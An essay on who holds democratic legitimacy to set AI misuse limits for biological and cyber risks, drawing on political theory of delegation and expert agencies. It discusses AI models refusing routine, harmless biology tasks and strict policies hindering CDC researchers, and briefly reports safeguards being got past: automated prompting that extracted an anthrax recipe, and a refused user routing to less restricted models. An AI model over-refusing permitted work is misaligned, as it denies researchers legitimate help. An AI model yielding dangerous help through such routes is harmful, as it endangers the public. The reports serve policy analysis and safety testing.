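# Do Expert Agencies Have More Democratic Legitimacy than AI Companies in Setting Misuse Limits?

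## Who draws misuse lines, and what legitimacy means

A misuse line is the point at which an AI model refuses a request, or its developer withholds a capability, because the answer or capability could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The companies that build the models draw most of these lines themselves. A regulator or a government safety institute may have a better democratic right to draw them, as many people assume. But this assumption treats several different jobs as one and doesn't specify what a democratic right to do them would consist of.

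Suppose a user asks a model why a procedure for growing an altered virus keeps failing and what to change. Many researchers could ask this while working on vaccines. A few people could ask it, perhaps in exactly the same words, because they want to make a pathogen spread. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine.

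In May 2026, automated filters at the AI company Anthropic flagged a request for help with a grant application, according to Leong (2026) in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. The research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Anthropic's model Claude refused, the user, who had ties to a military research institute, tried to reach less restricted models through a disguised connection. Anthropic shut down the accounts of the researchers it had flagged without being able to determine whether their intentions were benign or malicious, Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

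### Four tasks in one refusal

Deciding whether a model should answer a request involves four tasks: measuring what the model can do, estimating the resulting risk, choosing how much of that risk to accept, and enforcing the choice. One body could do all four, and AI companies currently come close to doing so.

Measurement is the most technical of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives a typical result. Beam scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting that virologists developed and reviewed, compared with a reference score of 21.1% for human experts. On a companion test about human pathogens, all 13 models in the comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts. Outsiders with access to the model and the questions could check such figures, and governments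 also do some of their own testing. The New York Times reported in May 2026, in an article carried by the Indian Express, that four government testers in London spent a day trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It declined when they asked directly but produced a recipe after a custom algorithm sent it thousands of automated prompts.

To estimate risk from a model's test score, someone has to guess how many people would attempt an attack, how much of the remaining laboratory work the model would spare them, and what they could have found out without it. The evidence for those guesses is thin. Several biosecurity specialists who spoke to The Irish Times cited Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people by releasing sarin gas on Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, as the sort of group AI might help. Companies make these estimates about their own products. The British testers also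 work with their country's security agencies to identify emerging threats, and here a state presumably has an advantage because it can draw on intelligence about who is attempting attacks.

Neither the score nor the estimate determines how much risk is tolerable. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a paper that tests how models handle biological tasks, says the acceptable level of dual-use risk is "not fixed by nature" but set by human values and norms of governance. The companies' behaviour supports this, because firms with similar products and information have tended to set different limits. OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to have models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. The same article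 says Anthropic's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Leong reports that Anthropic's newest models reject dual-use biology queries entirely.

*BioTIER* (2026), another test of refusals, describes the same split across the industry between refusing broad categories of biology and letting most of it through. More precise filters would shrink the conflict but not remove it, because some answers are useful to both kinds of user. A strict limit on those answers deprives patients of some benefit, while a loose one exposes everybody to a small chance of disaster. Companies currently decide how to trade these harms against each other.

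AI companies also enforce the limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind block suspicious queries, monitor accounts and run "trusted access" programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities. Anthropic acted voluntarily in the five cases it disclosed in September 2026, and the physician Céline Gounder stressed in *Anthropic report* (2026) that there were no legal guardrails behind its actions. Enforcement can also differ from the limits that were chosen. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that models often refused routine, harmless tasks because refusals depend on the surface wording of a request. An alarming keyword can trigger a refusal, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file can get through.

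Companies have not always acted alone. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national-security grounds, until the Commerce Secretary said he was satisfied, as NDTV reported in *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. So a government can enforce a limit when it wants to. But blocking whole models is a much blunter measure than deciding which virology questions a model should answer.

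Expertise matters a great deal in measuring and estimating, but less in choosing how much risk to accept, where there is no obvious reason to put a virologist's preference above a nurse's. Anyone who argues that experts should take over from companies therefore needs to specify which task the experts would take over.

### The case for a public body

The best-known statement of the common view comes from Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who created the UK's institute. He told the New York Times that companies cannot be left to "mark their own homework", and he called this "the job of democratic institutions". The worry is a conflict of interest. A developer that finds its own model too dangerous to answer virology questions loses customers by saying so, and the public cannot know how hard it looked for dangers.

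Taken literally, though, marking homework means checking answers against a standard, and someone else may have set the pass mark. Sunak's phrase is a good argument for public measurement, but a weaker one for letting the people who measure also choose how much risk everyone else must live with.

Two professors at McGill University go further in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation in 2026, calling for an independent regulator "with the power to say no". They draw on the examples of medicines and nuclear power. A drug company does not decide alone that its drug is safe to sell, and the operator of a nuclear plant does not certify its own reactor. They argue that societies concluded decades ago that some choices are too consequential to leave to those who profit from them. They add that the technical questions in such choices also involve moral ones about how safe is safe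 enough and who has to bear the harm that remains.

The analogy is strong on conflicts of interest but weaker as an argument about democracy, since taking a decision away from an interested company does not by itself give it to the public. The McGill paper argues that ordinary people should set the moral standards that the regulator then enforces, and it faults Canada's rules for government AI because these have so far relied on technical experts, instead of the public, to define what is acceptable. It also rejects consultation that officials can overrule as "participation-washing", meaning the appearance of public voice without public power. By that standard, an agency of experts acting on its own judgment would be only half of what the paper calls for.

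They also take up an obvious objection, that AI moves faster than any drug trial, has no single product to approve and ignores borders. They reply that a society can still make separate decisions, such as whether to release a powerful new model or let the police use one, and review them on a rolling basis. That works reasonably well for releases but less well for the virology question, which comes up repeatedly, in slightly different words, inside a model already on the market. A regulator could hardly rule on each request. It would have to write a general rule and leave the company to apply it, so the company would still make a good part of the practical decision.

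### What legitimacy means

The word "legitimacy" has two senses. Normative legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or constrains others. In the virology case, a body needs this right to be justified in stopping an honest researcher from getting her answer. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those affected, that a decision-maker has that right. The researcher grants it if she accepts the refusal because she thinks the proper authority made the rule, whether or not she is correct.

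Sociologists and philosophers tend to use "legitimacy" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that for the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if its participants have faith in its authority. Philosophers more often ask whether that authority is justified. Joseph Raz, for example, distinguishes effective authority, which people obey, from legitimate authority, which has the right to rule. David Beetham connects the two approaches by arguing that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than their approval. A survey can therefore show whom people trust to draw a misuse line, but it can't settle who has the right to draw it.

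The language of legitimacy developed around the state, but many recent writers find that too narrow, and Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies it to AI developers. He argues that they write rules that shape what people around the world can say and find out, and so hold public authority in practice without the public having authorized them in the ordinary way. In his view, good performance does not close that gap. He compares them to social media platforms, which hugely expanded people's access to speech and still faced a revolt over who had put them in charge. A shop does not normally need a mandate to decline a sale, and the same may seem true of an AI company. That comparison is strongest where a refused customer can buy from another seller, and it weakens as fewer firms hold a capability and more research depends on it.

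For the sources of legitimacy, political scientists use a three-part scheme that comes largely from work on the European Union. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, sets it out, building on Fritz Scharpf:

- Input legitimacy comes from the people's authorization of a decision and their influence on it. A virology line would have it if elected representatives had legislated on what models must refuse, and voters could remove them for getting it wrong.
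- Output legitimacy comes from results that serve the people. The line would have it if it kept serious help from would-be attackers without holding up vaccines.
- Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the procedure, including its openness, the reasons given, the hearing of objections and the accountability of those in charge. The line would have it if its author published the rule, explained refusals and let a blocked virologist appeal.

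*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a 2026 proposal, outlines one such procedure. Government would decide which new pathogen data need restricting, guarantee researchers an answer by a fixed deadline, and let them appeal to a neutral arbiter. But rules written by government don't always come with good procedures. The paper also criticizes earlier government policies that asked scientists whether it was "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would produce a more infectious pathogen. That test was vague, and people without the relevant expertise sometimes had to apply it.

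These sources of legitimacy can only partly substitute for one another. Schmidt argues that good results can offset weak participation, and strong participation can legitimate even an ineffective policy, but excellent procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure, however, can undermine both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's real achievements and strengthened the case of critics who said the EU had a democratic deficit, a shortfall in public control over its institutions. She adds that the "democratic" part of legitimacy lies mainly in input, its political side.

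If she is right, neither a company with an exemplary appeals process nor an agency with exemplary test reports can get democratic standing from procedure alone. She designed her scheme for a body that is far from voters but makes law, so it needs some care when applied to one that only tests and advises.

### Regulators, safety institutes and what "add" means

An expert agency is a public body whose officials are appointed for their knowledge, not elected. Some expert agencies are regulators, with legal power to make or enforce binding rules. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with road safety, where the US agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national safety standards. A safety institute tests AI models and advises on them, usually without power to compel or forbid anything. The analogy to drug and nuclear agencies describes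 regulators, but governments have mostly built safety institutes for AI.

The US center is a unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models for safety and capability. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is allocated $10 million a year.

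The UK's AI Security Institute employs roughly 100 people who test leading models for dangerous capabilities and try to break their safeguards. It has £360 million in government funding but no regulatory power.

Asking what such an agency adds means comparing a company that draws its line alone with one that draws it alongside the agency, given the agency's actual powers and controls. An ideal democracy, in which informed citizens deliberate over each category of biological question, is the wrong standard because every existing institution falls short of it, and that shortfall doesn't show which arrangement is better. Comparing a real company with an idealized regulator would be just as misleading.

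The comparison also has to be made task by task. When the UK institute's testers break a model's safeguards, they share the results with the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. This may well make the public safer, which would be a gain in output legitimacy. The testers have improved measurement and enforcement, but the company still chooses how much risk to accept, and voters have no more say than before in whether the virologist gets her answer. An agency could even reduce legitimacy if its involvement made the company's private choice look official without changing it.

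## Whether voters' authority passes to an expert agency

The usual argument that a regulator's unelected staff may set misuse limits rests on delegation, in which an elected body grants decision-making power to an unelected one within stated limits. Voters elect legislators, who pass a statute that creates the agency, gives it a purpose and limits its powers. The agency then writes a rule, for instance that models must not help anyone fix a failing procedure for growing certain altered viruses. A minister answers for the agency's work, courts can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute, and legislative committees can call in the agency's head to explain it. Voters who dislike the result can elect people who will change the rule or abolish the agency. A virologist who can't get an answer from a model because of the rule has had the same indirect say in it as every other voter.

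No such chain connects voters to an AI company. Its executives answer to its owners and directors, and its staff write the policy on what its models refuse. The virologist cannot vote the executives out, and she cannot ask a court whether they exceeded their mandate, because no public body gave them one.

Voters also have some power over companies. Alexander Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a review of two books on the subject, points out that politicians can pass a statute to fix anything that goes wrong in the private sector. If a company's virology line is too strict or too loose, a legislature can override it, much as it can override an agency. So the power to override cannot be the only difference between the two. With an agency, elected people have also decided in advance that there should be a line, what it is for and who draws it. When a company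 draws a line alone, legislators have not acted, and their silence may mean that they approve, that they cannot agree or that they have never considered the matter.

### Can a company earn public authority?

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, in *The Privatized State* (2020), argues that private actors cannot hold public authority however well they behave. Her argument, as Volokh's review explains, starts from a Kantian idea of freedom. A person is free when her plans do not depend on someone else's private will, and for that she needs rights that others must respect. But anyone who settles those rights on his own judgment imposes his will on everybody else, even if he is wise and kind. Only an authority that acts in everyone's name can make binding decisions about them. Cordelli thinks this authority must be a representative democracy, because under any other government people would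 have no active part in shaping the rules they live under. Whoever has the power to change citizens' rights and duties therefore needs valid democratic authorization, and must act in the name of all and carry out the people's shared will within the limits of the mandate.

Cordelli argues that a private firm fails this test even when it keeps to its government contract, because it has purposes of its own. Her example is WorkOpts, a firm that delivered welfare services under contracts with US states. The contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10% of them in jobs, while its parent company required an 8% profit. Caseworkers' time with each person fell drastically. The managers met the terms of the contract, but Cordelli denies that they acted in the government's name, because a public official may not ration help in order to make an 8% profit. *Democracy Is the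 Answer to Privatization* (2023) explains that, in her view, no improvement in efficiency, distributive justice or equality can compensate for a lack of legitimacy.

Volokh doubts that the defect is inherent in private firms, since a contract or statute can give them the same duties as a public agency. He notes that some contractors care about doing the job well, while some public employees care mostly about their pay. He also thinks actual politics looks little like Cordelli's picture of democracy, in which citizens and legislators reason their way towards a shared will. If real democracies fall far enough short of it, government and contractor are both illegitimate, and her theory does not show which is worse. Cordelli accepts that legitimacy comes in degrees and suggests judging governments by benchmarks such as their level of corruption. Volokh answers that this shows governments can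 have some legitimacy, but not that they have more than a well-regulated contractor.

Her argument is aimed at governments that hand public tasks to private firms, and a company that limits its own product is doing something different. Mast, Kettemann and Schulz (2024) write that in liberal legal systems private actors generally cannot bind strangers without their consent, and that the rules media companies and platforms make for themselves are not law and often rest on contract. A refusal policy looks much like those rules. The virologist had no right to the model's help before it refused, and the refusal did not change her rights or duties. She may still ask a colleague, read the literature or try another product. If public authority means the power to change people's rights and duties, the company is not exercising any, so it does no wrong by lacking a mandate.

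Cordelli's account of freedom, however, is wider than that test. In *The Privatized State*, a reply to critics that shares her book's title, Cordelli (2024) discusses a philanthropist who only ever adds to people's options. She argues that someone whose plans depend on the donations is still unfree, because those plans depend on another person's discretion. Having ten donors instead of one makes it easier to escape abuse, but it does not make the recipient independent. By this reasoning, a laboratory that relies on AI models would be unfree even if several companies competed to serve it. That conclusion seems too broad, because laboratories also rely on private suppliers of reagents and machines, and few people think those suppliers need a democratic mandate.

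The argument is much stronger when the state attaches legal consequences to a company's judgment. If a statute allowed only researchers whom an AI company had vetted for "trusted access" to work with certain viruses, the company would be deciding who has a legal right to do that work. According to Elena Icardi's commentary on the book, Cordelli concludes that a democratic government cannot legitimately delegate much of this authority to private actors.

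The appeal to contract also cannot justify the risk that an overly loose misuse limit puts on people who aren't the company's customers. A customer who accepts the terms of service has arguably agreed to refusals, but people who fall ill because a model answered the wrong user never agreed to that risk. Ordinary laws on dangerous products might protect them well enough without a special agency. Still, they have a claim to some public rule, a claim that the refused customer may not have.

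### Where the chain breaks

Cordelli is almost as critical of public agencies. No statute can settle every case in advance, so officials have to use their own judgment, and she argues that higher rules and chains of delegation cannot legitimize all of this discretion. Suppose a law requires a regulator to prevent "unreasonable risk" from AI, and an official decides that advice on growing one altered virus is too dangerous but advice on growing another is acceptable. Voters indirectly authorized the official to decide, but neither they nor anyone they elected made this decision.

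The vaguer an agency's mandate, the more its officials decide. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote *Unelected Power* (2018), a book on when democracies may hand power to independent agencies. In an essay drawn from it, The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he says that the US Congress has powerful incentives to delegate without setting clear goals. He adds that many independent regulators in advanced democracies have several vague objectives of equal rank. An agency told to promote both safety and innovation could defend almost any limit on AI help with virology. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a commentary on the book, cites insider trading as an example of how much discretion an agency can have. Congress made financial fraud a crime in 1934, but the actions of the US Securities and Exchange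 Commission (SEC) made insider trading a crime decades later.

Ministers sometimes set up a testing body by administrative decision, without a statute. Voters' authority then reaches the body only through those ministers. The legislature has not debated what the body is for, courts have no statutory limits to hold it to, and the next government can change its purpose without a vote. A body that only gives advice may not need much more than this, but it cannot claim that the legislature asked it to decide how much risk everyone should accept.

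Review can also fail because outsiders lack the information to judge an agency's work. Money and Banking notes that outsiders find it hard to assess how well the US central bank guards against financial crises, because much of the information is proprietary data about individual institutions and because officials work with foreign regulators behind closed doors. The problem would be worse for a misuse regulator, since fully explaining why an answer is dangerous could help an attacker. Legislators could hear the evidence in private, but voters would have to trust what the legislators told them.

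Officials can fulfill the mandate voters gave them and still carry out someone else's wishes. Cordelli imagines lawmakers with a mandate to pass a law that creates 1,000 jobs. They pass a particular law because wealthy donors promise them future benefits for it, and it creates the 1,000 jobs. The donors then change their minds and give them nothing. The lawmakers have fulfilled their mandate and taken no bribe, yet Cordelli argues that they carried out the donors' will and not the public's. An agency that adopted a developer's preferred virology limit because its officials hoped to work there would be in the same position, even if the limit was sensible. Icardi worries that this makes legitimacy depend too much on officials' inner motives. Cordelli replies that institutions can serve as a proxy for motives, through measures such as secure tenure, a duty of loyalty and limits on lobbying,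 all of which outsiders can check.

### Tucker's test

Tucker rejects expertise as a reason for making an agency independent, because experts can publish their advice and let politicians decide. The better reason, he argues, is that politicians sometimes cannot keep to a policy that nearly everyone wants, because breaking it brings benefits before the next election. Low inflation is the standard example. Officials who do not need votes, and whose reputations depend on the goal, can commit to it more credibly. He would insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only after wide public debate, and only if it meets seven conditions, which Money and Banking reprints. Each is paraphrased here, alongside what it would mean for a regulator that sets misuse limits.

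| Tucker's condition | Applied to a misuse line |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | They would have to say which harms matter and how much useful research they would give up to prevent them |
| Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost | Hardly anyone wants an engineered epidemic, but people may disagree about how much delay to vaccines is worth accepting |
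| Politicians have trouble committing to a settled policy | They might loosen a limit to please an industry, or tighten it after a scare |
| The agency's tools can be expected to work, and there are experts outside it | Models can be tricked into answering, and outside experts may not see the sensitive evidence |
| The agency makes no big choices about values, distribution or political power | Choosing between slower medicine and a small chance of disaster is a choice about values |
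| The legislature can oversee both the agency and the wider policy | Committees would need access to test results and staff who understand them |
| Society can give officials the esteem that ties them to the goal | Officials would get little public credit for attacks that never happen |

The condition on values is the hardest to meet. A regulator would fail it if it measured a model's abilities and then chose for itself how much risk the public should bear. A legislature could avoid this problem by setting the acceptable level of risk first. For financial stability, Tucker suggests that the law could limit how often a severe crisis should be expected over a given period and leave the agency to work out how to stay within the limit. For AI, a legislature could similarly state how much extra help to an attacker is too much, and which kinds of research deserve protection even at some risk.

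The legislature would then need a way to tell whether the agency had kept to the standard. Mass attacks are rare, so ten years without one might reflect a well-chosen limit, an unnecessarily strict one or luck. The legislature would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards and how often it refuses harmless researchers. These measures are imperfect, but a committee could track them from year to year.

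Tucker's alternative, in which experts advise and politicians decide, assumes that politicians receive the advice, but they don't when a safety institute reports its findings only to a developer. Whether the US center or the UK institute meets his conditions depends on their powers and records.

### The price of independence

An agency can lose its democratic standing through too much independence or too little. If a regulator is well insulated from politics, a minister cannot get an exemption for a favoured company. But voters who think the limit on virology is leading to deaths cannot quickly change it either, and the officials' terms may outlast the government those voters elect. If politicians control the agency closely, an election can change the limit within months, but so can a president who wants to punish one developer or help friends at another.

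The SEC is close to politics. Congress reviews its budget every year, its commissioners are openly partisan, and by convention its chair resigns when a new president takes office. Tucker thinks it is right not to insulate the commission fully, because it has to trade off competing values, but he also thinks this closeness makes it a less credible guardian of financial stability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects borrowers and other customers of financial firms, was formally independent. It had a single director and virtually set its own budget, drawing the money from the central bank. This put a great deal of power in one office, and after the 2016 election the president's budget director took over as acting head. Money and Banking describes sharp, politically driven changes at the bureau.

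Tucker's design rules are meant to soften the conflict, though they don't remove it. He wants committees whose members have equal votes and long, staggered terms, with more than one elected politician having a say in appointments. Any power for politicians to override the agency should be written into the statute, and they should have to use it publicly. One of his rules for emergencies seems well suited to AI. An agency should try to consult elected representatives before taking steps that are technically within its powers but that legislators never contemplated.

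### Depoliticized bodies and blind deference

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Philip Pettit (2004) argues for keeping politicians at a distance from certain decisions. He starts from the old principle that nobody should judge their own cause. Elected officials want to be re-elected, so the public cannot count on them to consider only the common good when votes are at stake. Many countries already let commissions draw electoral boundaries and central banks set interest rates for this reason.

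Pettit also worries about what a politician can do with one shocking case. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over a terrible crime that a prisoner had committed while on furlough from a Massachusetts jail. The state's crime figures compared favourably with those elsewhere, but Dukakis looked soft on crime, and politicians around the world learned to avoid looking the same. Something similar could happen with AI. If one attacker used a chatbot to make a pathogen, any politician who defended letting chatbots answer virology questions would be open to attack, however many researchers those answers had helped. Pettit would give such matters to a commission, with parliament keeping ultimate control at arm's length.

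Pettit can call this democratic because he revises what democracy means. He concedes that giving power to appointed bodies conflicts with democracy if democracy means rule by the people's collective will. He prefers a conception in which democracy makes government act on the considerations that people accept, in open debate, as relevant for everyone. A complaint that a limit would delay treatment for poor patients would count, but one region's wish to attract an AI company would not. In a later paper, *Two-Dimensional Democracy, National and International*, Pettit (2005) describes democracy as having an electoral side and a "contestatory" side, in which people can challenge decisions, for instance before independent courts.

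This supports some agencies more than others. Pettit's sentencing commission would represent the people as a whole as well as relevant expertise and opinion, which makes it very different from a panel of virologists and security officials. His principle also counts against companies, because a developer deciding how dangerous its own product is judges its own cause even more plainly than a politician does.

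In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Cristina Lafont (2020) objects to arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly to other people's political decisions. She does not object to delegation itself or ask citizens to master technical subjects. By her definition, deference is politically blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision-maker to decide as that person would with the relevant information and time to think. Someone who knows nothing about virology can defer to a virologist on whether a test was sound, but has no particular reason to think the virologist shares their view of how much danger is worth accepting for faster vaccines.

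In Lafont's view, the arrangement is not made democratic by citizens having agreed to it and being able to withdraw their agreement. People who authorize a dictator to make every political decision do not live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later. This is a serious problem for the simple version of the delegation argument, which relies heavily on voters' power to undo the delegation. It also counts against companies, since a legislature's ability to intervene someday gives citizens no reason to expect a developer's choices to match their own.

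Lafont's requirement is fairly modest, however. She asks only that people have some reason to expect the decisions to match their own values and aims, not that everyone endorse every law. A statute that ranked the goals of a misuse limit could give people such a reason if the agency also published its reasons for applying the statute as it did, whereas an instruction to rely on the experts' judgment could not.

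Finding a workable alternative to expert judgment is harder. Cordelli proposes that officials draft rules and hold public hearings, and that juries of randomly chosen citizens be able to veto a rule that ignores something important raised at the hearings. Volokh asks why the jurors' decision would be less of an imposition than the officials'. Lafont also considers it politically blind to defer to the decisions of a random sample. Her worry may apply less to a veto, which is a smaller power than deciding, but a jury that blocked a safety rule would still have chosen a risk for everyone else.

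### Whether good procedure can replace authorization

An agency could have a good deal of what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy without a clear mandate from voters. The political scientist Jens Steffek argues that her concept can make technocratic rule look more acceptable than it is. An agency that lacks authorization may point to its good procedures instead. Schmidt herself denies that procedure can make up for missing input, so the danger is mainly that officials might misuse her theory.

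Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about companies. He discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta set up to review decisions about posts on its platforms. In his account, reasoned rulings can legitimate how Meta moderates speech, but they cannot justify its having that power, because good procedure cannot substitute for "public authorship."

His remedy is to move the writing of important AI rules into institutions that people already accept as entitled to make them, and he organizes it around three principles:

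- Integration means that a recognized public body adopts the rules in the open, explains the value trade-offs and revises them on a schedule. For a virology line this could be a statute or a code that developers follow under a regulator's supervision.
- Familiarity means that ordinary people can find and understand the rules. The public body would publish a plain-language rulebook, keep its terms stable and record every change.
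- Contestation means a real second look. A refused researcher could appeal within a fixed time to an impartial reviewer who has access to the evidence and can reverse the decision.

These principles are somewhat hard to apply to misuse limits. A rulebook that described every blocked procedure in detail would give attackers a list of what to look for, so part of it would have to stay general or secret. Companies also sell the same model in many countries, and a rule written by one country's legislature has no authority from voters elsewhere. Abiri accepts that a single global settlement rarely wins recognition and suggests that countries add their own rules to a common base. Codes supervised by a regulator carry the public's authority only if the regulator has that authority itself, so a vague mandate for the regulator also weakens the code's authority.

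Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, and the evidence he cites shows how much it can differ from the right to rule. Fu, Xu and Zhang found that people in China saw controversial policies, including censorship of online speech, as more legitimate when the government put them into legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than legal form. A misuse regulator with clear rules and a polite appeals process might therefore win wide acceptance even if no elected body had decided what risks it should allow.

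## Whether good results can justify decisions by experts

An agency with a vague mandate, or none, cannot claim much authority from voters. Its defenders can still argue that people should accept its decisions because those decisions serve them well. For example, if a panel of virologists set limits that stopped attacks and let vaccine research continue, it might seem petty to object that no one had elected the panel.

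In 1970, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated the argument about good results from the one about voters' authority. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) explains the difference using Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". Each gives a reason why someone might have a moral duty to obey a collective decision she dislikes. Government by the people, the input side of legitimacy, creates the duty because laws that express citizens' own preferences do not impose an outside will on them. Government for the people, the output side, creates it because a government can solve problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets or by voluntary cooperation.

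Misuse looks like the kind of problem Scharpf has in mind. One careful developer can't prevent an attack by refusing a question that a rival's model will answer. In the February 2026 version of its safety policy, which the opinion blog vizierprime quotes, Anthropic similarly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A rule that binds every developer could therefore protect people in a way that no single company can. But only a regulator could enforce such a rule, so this argument does little to justify decisions by a safety institute.

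Scharpf also asks for more than good outcomes. He argues that a government for the people must not use its powers against minorities or to benefit officials and their clients. He relies on constitutional rights, independent courts, public debate and elections to prevent this. A panel with a good record but no such checks would only partly meet his standard.

Authority based on results is also fragile. Scharpf argues elsewhere that people need stronger reasons to comply when a decision affects their vital interests or deepest convictions. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) observed that the European Union had mostly avoided legitimacy problems because its policies had broad agreement among governments. After a series of crises, Scharpf (2017) concluded that arguments from results had lost much of their force. If an agency relied on results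 alone, the first serious attack its tests missed would similarly weaken its claim to authority.

### Policies without losers

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studies regulation, argues that good results are enough to justify policies made by unelected regulators only when those policies are Pareto-efficient, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. Redistributive policies have losers, so he would leave them to elected politicians. He argues that if a majority controlled Pareto-efficient policies, it would change them to suit its short-term wishes, at the expense of the minority and of its own long-term interests.

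Like Tucker, Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, thinks the main reason to delegate is that politicians struggle to make believable long-term promises. Nearly thirty US states created commissions to regulate utilities between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investors. Majone gives less weight to politicians' ignorance, because they write very detailed tax laws and can hire advisers. He also discusses a less flattering explanation, that delegation lets legislators avoid blame. AI would give them plenty of reason to do this. A legislator who votes for a limit on virology answers could be blamed for an epidemic if the limit is too loose and for a delayed vaccine if it is too strict.

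Majone thinks elected politicians should have the last word when an agency's decisions have large effects outside its own field, as when an environmental rule puts many people out of work. He writes that such effects create value conflicts "which only electorally accountable policy-makers should resolve". Under German competition law, for example, the economics minister can approve a merger that the Cartel Office has blocked. Ministers rarely use this power, because they must first obtain the opinion of another independent body and the decision is public. A health minister could have a similar power to override a misuse limit that was holding up a vaccine.

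Majone thinks ministers' power to interfere with an agency should be neither too easy nor too hard to use. Nobody will believe the agency's commitments if ministers can interfere easily, but the agency loses legitimacy if they can hardly interfere at all. He criticizes the European Central Bank on this ground, because it has to give the public little more than an annual report and politicians can change its status only through a treaty amendment that every member state accepts.

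Andrew Moravcsik (2002) defends unelected bodies on broader grounds in *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’*. He argues that critics compare the EU with an ideal democracy when they should compare it with real ones, which also delegate a great deal to courts, central banks and regulators. He gives three justifications for shielding such bodies from direct political contest. They save citizens from having to study matters that hardly anyone has time for. They protect individuals and minorities from majorities. And because they are less democratic in a narrow sense, they can represent the majority better than elected politicians, who are often captured by small groups with a lot at stake. In trade policy, for example, a few protected industries tend to defeat consumers, whose interests are more diffuse.

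All three justifications could apply to misuse limits. Few people want to study virology, honest researchers are a minority that a frightened majority might treat badly, and potential victims of an epidemic do not form a lobby. But Moravcsik's conclusion depends heavily on the constraints the EU works under. At the time, its budget was capped at about 1.3% of the region's economic output, ordinary laws needed between 74% and 100% of the weighted votes of national governments, and national officials implemented most of its rules. An agency whose single director answers to one minister would have few of these constraints. Moravcsik gives reasons to consider creating such an agency, but his defence of the EU does not show that the agency would be legitimate.

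### Who loses from a refusal

Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, reply to Majone and Moravcsik. They accept that a policy which reliably has no losers need not go through elections, but they think such policies are much rarer than Majone suggests. Freer trade hurts firms that sell only at home, and limits on factory emissions hurt the factories. They place policies on a continuum. Court rulings on property and technical standards for food safety are at one end, because there are few correct answers and the law has largely settled who bears the cost. Interest rates and competition policy come next, followed by most rules for the common market. Spending is at the other end, because it clearly creates winners and losers.

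Misuse limits belong at different points on this continuum. Nearly everyone wants to prevent mass death. If a user asks for a complete plan to spread an engineered virus through a city, hardly any honest person loses when the model refuses, and an expert can identify such a request about as well as a food inspector can identify poison. But when a virologist asks why her altered virus will not grow, she loses something if the model refuses, and so may the patients who would have used her vaccine. Cyberattacks raise the same problem. A hospital's security staff may need to see how an attack works to stop it, and a refusal leaves them exposed while a skilled attacker finds another way in.

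Majone could answer that the virologist also benefits from a lower risk of an epidemic. She may well be better off overall if the limit reduces that risk enough. But her loss is certain, while her share of the benefit may be tiny, and a patient who dies waiting for a treatment gets nothing in return. A government could reduce these losses by giving vetted researchers access to the blocked answers. This would bring the policy closer to Majone's ideal, although students and scientists at little-known laboratories might find it hard to get vetted. His argument therefore supports an agency that blocks plainly murderous requests, but under his principle, elected politicians should decide who bears the losses from limits on dual-use questions.

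Follesdal and Hix's second objection would apply even if experts gave people exactly what they now want. Voters form opinions on most policies only as parties argue about them. A party that hopes to win power has a reason to offer an alternative and explain what is wrong with the present policy. Moravcsik thinks voters ignore much of what the EU does because they care little about the issues it handles. Follesdal and Hix answer that voters may care little because no party has given them a choice.

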